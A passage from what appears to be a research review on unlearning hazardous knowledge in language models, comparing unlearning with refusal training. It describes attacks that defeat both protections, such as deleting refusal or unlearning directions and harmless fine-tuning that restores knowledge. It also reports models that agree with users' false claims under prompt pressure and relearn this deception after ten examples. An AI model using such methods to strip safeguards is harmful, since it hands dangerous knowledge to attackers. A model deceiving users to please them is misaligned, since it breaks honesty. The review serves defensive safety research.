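Starting from random weights means repeating much of the original training. Lee and colleagues therefore developed UNDO, which partly damages the unlearned model and then repairs it through distillation. It changes each weight as follows:

new weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × random number

At α = 0, the network is unchanged. As α approaches 1, less of it remains, and β sets the size of the noise that replaces it. Distillation from the undamaged unlearned model then repairs the network. More damage gave more protection but also required more distillation. On the Korean and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting produced a model as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much compute.

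The test on hazardous knowledge used Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion weights. The model had learned biology and cybersecurity in ordinary pretraining, which makes the test more realistic. Lee and colleagues unlearned each subject with RMU or MaxEnt, shrank every weight to 75% of its value, and distilled. They then attacked each method with several mixtures of hazardous and harmless text, including forget-set material, and kept the most successful attack. UNDO improved resistance in both subjects but lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.88 points on average.

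On WMDP, SAM and RepNoise offered protection similar to UNDO's for the same loss of general ability, so UNDO no longer had the clear advantage it showed on the small tasks. Lee and colleagues think the distillation used to repair the model was too short. It used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion Gemma had learned from.

There was too little data to repair more damage. The original model scored 55% on MMLU. After repair, it scored 49% when the weights had been shrunk by 25%, but 37% when they had been shrunk by 35%. With the 60% shrinkage that had worked on the small tasks, the score fell to 25%, the level of guessing. Repairing that much damage on the small tasks had taken about 20% to 35% of the original amount of training data. At that rate, Gemma would need 400 to 700 billion tokens. A large developer could afford that, especially if it already planned to distil the model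 into a cheaper one, but the Gemma experiment does not show that the protection would then match filtering.

### Keeping hazardous text out of the original training

Filtering prevents a model from learning the hazardous material, so it is not unlearning and can't repair an existing model. It does give researchers a real language model that has seen little or none of the relevant text, a comparison that most experiments on WMDP lack.

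O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They had a language model extract key terms from the roughly 24,000 papers in the WMDP biology forget set. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. Many of the removed documents were probably harmless, but the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

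Their weaker filter was more selective in the last part of training, which used higher-quality and more specialised text. At that stage, a small classifier checked documents containing suspicious terms and kept those that seemed safe. The whole filtering process used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, and the filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models by fine-tuning them on text related to biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best defences applied after training. One of those defences was circuit breaking, which pushes activations on harmful text away from their original directions. Because the attack data was hazardous, any improvement could be new learning rather than recovered knowledge. A model without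 the knowledge would be expected to improve slowly.

Some unlearned models, by contrast, recover within a few dozen steps. The comparison with RMU on Llama or Zephyr is only approximate, since the models and attacks differ. The unfiltered model in this study was also fairly weak. It scored about 50% on WMDP biology, so filtering could lower the score by only about 25 points before it reached chance. A larger model might infer more of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. The models discussed here under the newer defences have at most about eight billion weights, so the effect of size is uncertain.

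O'Brien and colleagues have released both the filtered and unfiltered models and suggest using them to study unlearning. A researcher could apply unlearning to the unfiltered model, then fine-tune both models on the same harmless and hazardous texts. If unlearning had removed the knowledge, neither model should gain it from the harmless text, and both should learn it from the hazardous text at a similar speed.

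Even the filtered models could use hazardous information that someone supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped against this, but attacks that combined fine-tuning with such information defeated every defence O'Brien and colleagues tested.

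## Whether unlearning and refusal training fail together

A developer could train a model to refuse hazardous requests and also to unlearn the knowledge needed to answer them. The second protection adds little if whatever defeats one usually defeats the other. Directional ablation and benign fine-tuning each work against both protections, but most experiments tested the two in separate models.

### Gap recovered from each protection

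The three versions of Zephyr-7B that Łucki and colleagues tested give the most direct comparison, since they came from the same model and lost about the same amount on WMDP biology. These are the shares of that gap that each intervention recovered, worked out from their scores (in per cent):

| Intervention | RMU | DPO (refusal training) | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ten harmless biology examples | 92 | 80 | 66 |
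| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 94 | 81 | 51 |
| Deleting a direction at each layer | 101 | 62 | 45 |
| Pruning the responsible weights | 70 | 62 | 31 |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 6 | 56 | 26 |

Whenever the intervention changes the model, more hazardous knowledge is recovered after refusal training (DPO) than after unlearning with NPO, but less than after unlearning with RMU. Whether a method counts as unlearning therefore does not predict how well the suppression will hold.

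The order is different when someone only reads the activations. They can recover the most knowledge from the DPO model and the least from the RMU model. RMU's advantage matters little in practice, because anyone who can read a model's activations can usually change them too.

The ranking of NPO and DPO is also unstable. In a later study, ablation recovered over 90% of the biology gap in two other NPO models, compared with 45% for the NPO model in the table. That difference is larger than the one between the DPO model and either of its neighbours in the table.

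To make the comparison fair, Łucki and colleagues trained the DPO model to refuse questions on the unlearned topics rather than harmful requests in general. Chat models usually receive broader refusal training, so the results are weaker evidence about that training.

Che and colleagues covered more models, attacking nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in addition to their 65 unlearned models. Eight of the nine were trained to refuse and one was trained to comply with everything. Che and colleagues used principal component analysis to look for a few factors that could account for which attacks worked on which models. Three factors explained 89% of the variation among the unlearned models and 96% among the other nine. They infer from the 89% figure that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

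The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because eight factors can always account for all the variation among nine models. Che and colleagues also analysed the two groups separately, so the factors may differ between groups. The results suggest that similar tools work on both protections, but they don't show that the protections share a mechanism.

### Whether RMU is a form of refusal

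Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods are "not different from safety training". They argue that unlearning and safety training both hide knowledge instead of erasing it. Both depend on particular activation directions and a small share of the weights, and fine-tuning on unrelated data quickly undoes both.

Arditi and Chughtai described RMU as partly shallow, because some of its effect came from the junk vector, and partly deep, because something else still lowered the score without that vector. A WMDP co-author replied that he was no longer sure whether to class RMU as unlearning or as robust refusal. He suggested that a better description was "circuit breaking", the name of a later method that extended RMU to more kinds of harm.

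In the August 2026 test of ILU-RMU, deleting an unlearning direction raised the model's WMDP score, but deleting the refusal direction did not. *Beyond Forgetting* measured how unlearning affects refusal. Models refused about as often as before when its unlearning methods used a random vector. When the methods used the refusal vector, one variant made models refuse harmless instructions and another stopped them from refusing harmful ones.

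The separate directions in ILU-RMU rule out the strictest reading of Łucki and colleagues' conclusion, that unlearning is simply refusal. The main argument still holds, because two separate mechanisms can both hide knowledge and be easy to undo.

"Robust refusal" describes RMU's behavior better than its mechanism. Like a refusing model, an RMU model detects a hazardous subject and then fails to answer, but it fails because noise disrupts its later layers. "Circuit breaking" describes this mechanism better. Attacks also show that RMU is not robust when the weights are open, though its designers had mainly considered other settings.

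The separation of the two directions neither supports nor contradicts Arditi and Chughtai's account, because their junk vector was random to begin with. The full recovery of Zephyr's biology score counts against their claim that part of the unlearning is deep. The only remaining sign of deep unlearning may be the poor quality of the answers that restored models write.

*Willing but Unable* (2026) separates willingness from ability by deleting the refusal direction from code-writing models and asking them to insert vulnerabilities into programs. The deletion let the larger models use skill they already had. It had almost no effect on a model with three billion weights, which had already refused at most 7% of the requests and often could not make the edit.

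With its refusal direction deleted, ILU-RMU looked much like that small model, willing to answer but unable. The small model lacked the skill, but ILU-RMU regained much of its score once the researcher deleted an unlearning direction. A model that still can't answer after losing its refusals may therefore have lost the knowledge, or a second mechanism may just be suppressing it.

### Two protections and directional ablation

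The same kind of tool can break both protections, but a single use of it may not break both. In ILU-RMU, an attacker needs two directions, and the unlearning direction is harder to estimate well without the original model, so unlearning would add some work for this attacker. Once someone has found both directions, they can project both out of the weights and share the edited model with anyone.

Unlearning and refusal training might still share an earlier stage that detects dangerous subjects. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) describes evidence that the usual refusal direction captures more than refusal. When Petrov calculated the direction using harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones, it no longer controlled refusals, so the usual direction may owe part of its effect to the difference in topic between harmful and harmless prompts. Deleting the usual direction from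 ILU-RMU did not reverse the unlearning, so the unlearning does not depend on it. Both protections could still depend on some other signal of hazardous content, in which case suppressing that signal would defeat both at once.

A second safeguard helps little if it protects the first against only one kind of intervention. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* examines refusal-trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with up to eight billion weights. The models also had TAR or a similar defence, SEAM, which was meant to preserve refusals through later fine-tuning. Deleting the refusal direction still made the models comply, because the attack involved no fine-tuning.

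### Two protections and harmless fine-tuning

Benign fine-tuning is more likely to break both protections at once, since the attacker doesn't have to target either. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, substantially weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although less than training on harmful data did. Fine-tuning on GSM8K also restored most of the biology score of an RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

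The two results suggest that a single fine-tuning run on mathematics problems could weaken both unlearning and refusal training in the same model, but neither experiment establishes this. The August 2026 test reported WMDP and MMLU scores after fine-tuning but no refusal rates, and the models in *RefusalGuard* had not undergone unlearning.

Che and colleagues came close to directly testing whether unlearning and refusal training fail together. They fine-tuned both groups of models on the same benign Wikipedia text. Their unlearned models may have had both protections, because all of them came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse. But they measured only biology knowledge in the unlearned group and only compliance with harmful requests in the other.

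Harmless fine-tuning may not weaken unlearning and refusal training equally. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2 kept most of its refusals after training on ordinary instruction data. If a model with both protections behaved like this, harmless fine-tuning could restore most of the unlearned knowledge and leave refusals as the main obstacle to obtaining it.

*LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data removed refusals from 16 models, including three closed models fine-tuned through their providers' own services. The samples contain nothing harmful but target the phrases models use to begin a refusal, so the method goes beyond ordinary benign fine-tuning. Its effect on unlearned knowledge is an open question, although unlearning has proved fragile under fine-tuning on many kinds of harmless data.

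Installing one protection can also damage the other. In the August 2026 test, unlearning had destroyed IDK-AP's tendency to refuse and made the RMU version refuse less often than the original Llama. If a developer unlearns first and trains refusals afterwards, the refusal training could bring the knowledge back, because it is further fine-tuning. A developer who combines the two would need to measure both refusals and hazardous knowledge after the last training step.

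### An unlearned behaviour that came back

*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) is a useful intermediate case because it applies unlearning to a behaviour, and refusal is also a behaviour. It covers two reasoning models with 32 billion weights, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Such a model may answer a question correctly in a neutral setting but agree with a user's mistake when its system prompt tells it to please the user. Tang and Khanna count this as deception because the model contradicts something it otherwise asserts.

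The model should keep the fact and lose only the link between the pressure and the false answer. For each question in the forget set, Tang and Khanna collected the model's own answers with and without the pressure. Their method, PACT, trains the model to acknowledge the pressure in its reasoning, decline to follow it, and then give its honest answer. It also trains on harmless system-prompt tasks so that the model doesn't learn to ignore all system prompts. Deception on new questions fell from 66.6% to 1.0% in QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% in R1.

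They then fine-tuned the unlearned models for ten steps, using one deceptive example at each step. The table shows how often the models asserted the user's false claim on questions that were not in this training. An automatic text matcher produced these figures, so they include some honest errors (in per cent):

| Model | Original | After PACT | Ten examples from the forget set | Ten examples on other questions |
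|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 71.1 | 2.9 | 59.3 | 71.8 |
| R1 | 63.1 | 6.8 | 78.6 | 77.7 |

These examples openly teach deception, so part of the increase could be new learning. As a control, Tang and Khanna gave the original models the same kind of training. It made them deceptive on only 44% and 31% of the questions they had originally answered honestly. Relearning was faster, which suggests that much of the behaviour had survived in the weights. In R1, which ended up above its original rate, some of the increase was probably new learning.

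Harmless fine-tuning, by contrast, had little effect. Tang and Khanna trained a simpler version of their unlearned models for 100 steps on the original models' honest answers to related, neutral questions. The rate of false claims rose only from 1.1% to 2.2% in QwQ and from 4.9% to 5.8% in R1. They contrast this result with safety training, which benign fine-tuning often weakens.

This was a mild test, however. The models already gave such answers a high probability, so training on them should have changed the weights only slightly. It also reinforced honesty, the behaviour that unlearning had trained into the models. Training on mathematics problems or other people's writing would be a harder test of resistance to harmless data.

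Activation measurements suggest why ten deceptive examples were enough. The unlearned models still detected the pressure, but a shift in their late layers counteracted its effect, and a few training steps could cancel that shift. Similarly, Łucki and colleagues' DPO model still computed many correct answers before suppressing them.

Tang and Khanna also tried simulating the attack during unlearning, as TAR does, with the simpler version of their method. After an attack with ten forget-set examples, the rate of false claims was only 4.0% in QwQ and 10.7% in R1. The protection failed in QwQ after 25 examples, and tripling the size of the attacker's training steps brought the rates back to 72.9% and 49.5%. The models also became worse at following ordinary system-prompt instructions. The simpler method alone had already reduced adherence from 94.2% to 74.8% in QwQ and from 82.4% to 54.8% in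 R1, and adding the simulated attack reduced it further, to 70.6% and 45.0%.

### The probability that both protections fail

Let A be the event that an attack disables the refusals, and B the event that it restores the unlearned knowledge. The probability that both happen is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Multiplying P(A) by P(B) is valid only if unlearning and refusal training fail independently, a condition that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives for multiplying the failure rates of several layers of defence.

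Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 attackers each fine-tune a model protected by both unlearning and refusal training. The refusals fail in 40 cases, and the knowledge returns in 30. If the failures are independent, both occur in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of cases. But if the knowledge returns in 28 of the 40 cases where the refusals fail (70%), both protections fail in 28% of all cases, more than twice as many. If the knowledge returned only when the refusals also failed, the figure would be 30%, and refusal training would stop no attackers beyond those unlearning had already stopped.

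The two protections can also fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. When an attack on ILU-RMU deleted only the refusal direction, the probability that unlearning failed given that refusal had failed was close to zero. It would be much higher if the attacker also deleted an unlearning direction. The joint failure rate can therefore vary with the attack.

Differences in attackers' skill can make refusal training and unlearning fail together even if the two protections share no mechanism. In the invented example, refusals fail 40% of the time and unlearning fails 30% of the time. Those totals would arise if half of the attackers were skilled and broke the refusals 70% of the time and the unlearning 50% of the time, while the unskilled half broke each 10% of the time. Even if the two failures were independent within each group, both would occur in (0.7 ×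 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 2 = 18% of cases, compared with 12% under full independence. Someone who saw only the overall rates might conclude that the protections shared a weakness.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier study of seven other defences, all against jailbreaks. In all 15 pairs that could be measured, the two defences tended to fail on the same attacks, though nearly all of these associations disappeared among attacks of similar difficulty. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that Knight and Leveson found the same problem in software decades ago. Independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because similarly trained people make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem.

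To estimate P(B given A) for unlearning, a researcher could take one model that reliably refuses and has unlearned hazardous biology, fine-tune many copies of it on various harmless datasets, and measure refusals and recovered knowledge in every copy. For both measurements, experts would need to check written answers rather than rely on multiple-choice scores.

### How the attacker's access changes the answer

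With open weights, the correlation between failures hardly matters if each protection is easy to break. If attackers succeed against each one 95% of the time, both must fail in at least 90% of cases, whatever the correlation.

Refusals in current open models seem to be weak against tampering. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models and searched for the most effective settings for each. It scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model complied. For every model, at least one attack brought this score above 0.74 while lowering the result on a test of general ability by no more than a tenth. This was true even of five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including TAR and circuit breaking.

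Combining protections against an attacker who has the weights is most useful if at least one of them is hard to undo. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking made models trained on filtered data more resistant to attacks on their activations. Filtering had kept much of the hazardous knowledge out of those models, so an attacker could not recover it just by disabling the circuit breaking.

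A single harmless fine-tuning run matters most when the attacker is a customer of a fine-tuning service, because such customers can't delete activation directions. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored the original WMDP biology score in models unlearned with several existing methods. The paper's own method, K-FADE, was the most resistant to such text but still failed against related documents. However, the provider can modify the model after the customer's run. Adding the weight change saved from the first unlearning run lowered the score again, even after a customer had trained on the forget set.

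This would let a provider avoid running unlearning separately for each customer, which Li and colleagues' proposal seemed to require. The provider would also have to restore refusals, since the customer's training may have weakened those too. *RefusalGuard* offers one way to preserve refusals during fine-tuning, by protecting the directions that control them. This would not automatically protect unlearning if it uses a separate direction.

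Combining unlearning with refusal training could help most against users who can only send prompts, because they can't alter either protection. A jailbreak may stop the refusals but leave the knowledge suppressed, although some prompts defeat unlearning too. Shankar and colleagues stress that an unlearning method's security extends only to the kinds of attacker it has been tested against. Researchers likewise need to test the combination as a whole against each kind of attacker.

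### What developers report

Published research has little information on which protections developers combine. Hossain and colleagues describe the Llama family as having had substantial safety training, but list the details as unknown for Mistral and Qwen, including the 2025 Qwen3 models. Che and colleagues found no report that Meta's safety testers had tried altering the weights or activations of the older Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release.

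Outsiders can still remove refusals from the open models of 2026. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compares recent models such as Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 with their predecessors and finds that removing refusals has not become uniformly harder.

There is even less evidence about unlearning in released products. Researchers made the unlearned versions of Zephyr and Llama in the experiments above by editing chat models after their release. A developer could instead apply unlearning during the original safety training, with more data and computing power, and unlearning and refusal training might then interact differently. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether the unlearning had worked, since Shankar and colleagues find that the field has no way to certify that knowledge has been removed from a deployed model rather than suppressed.
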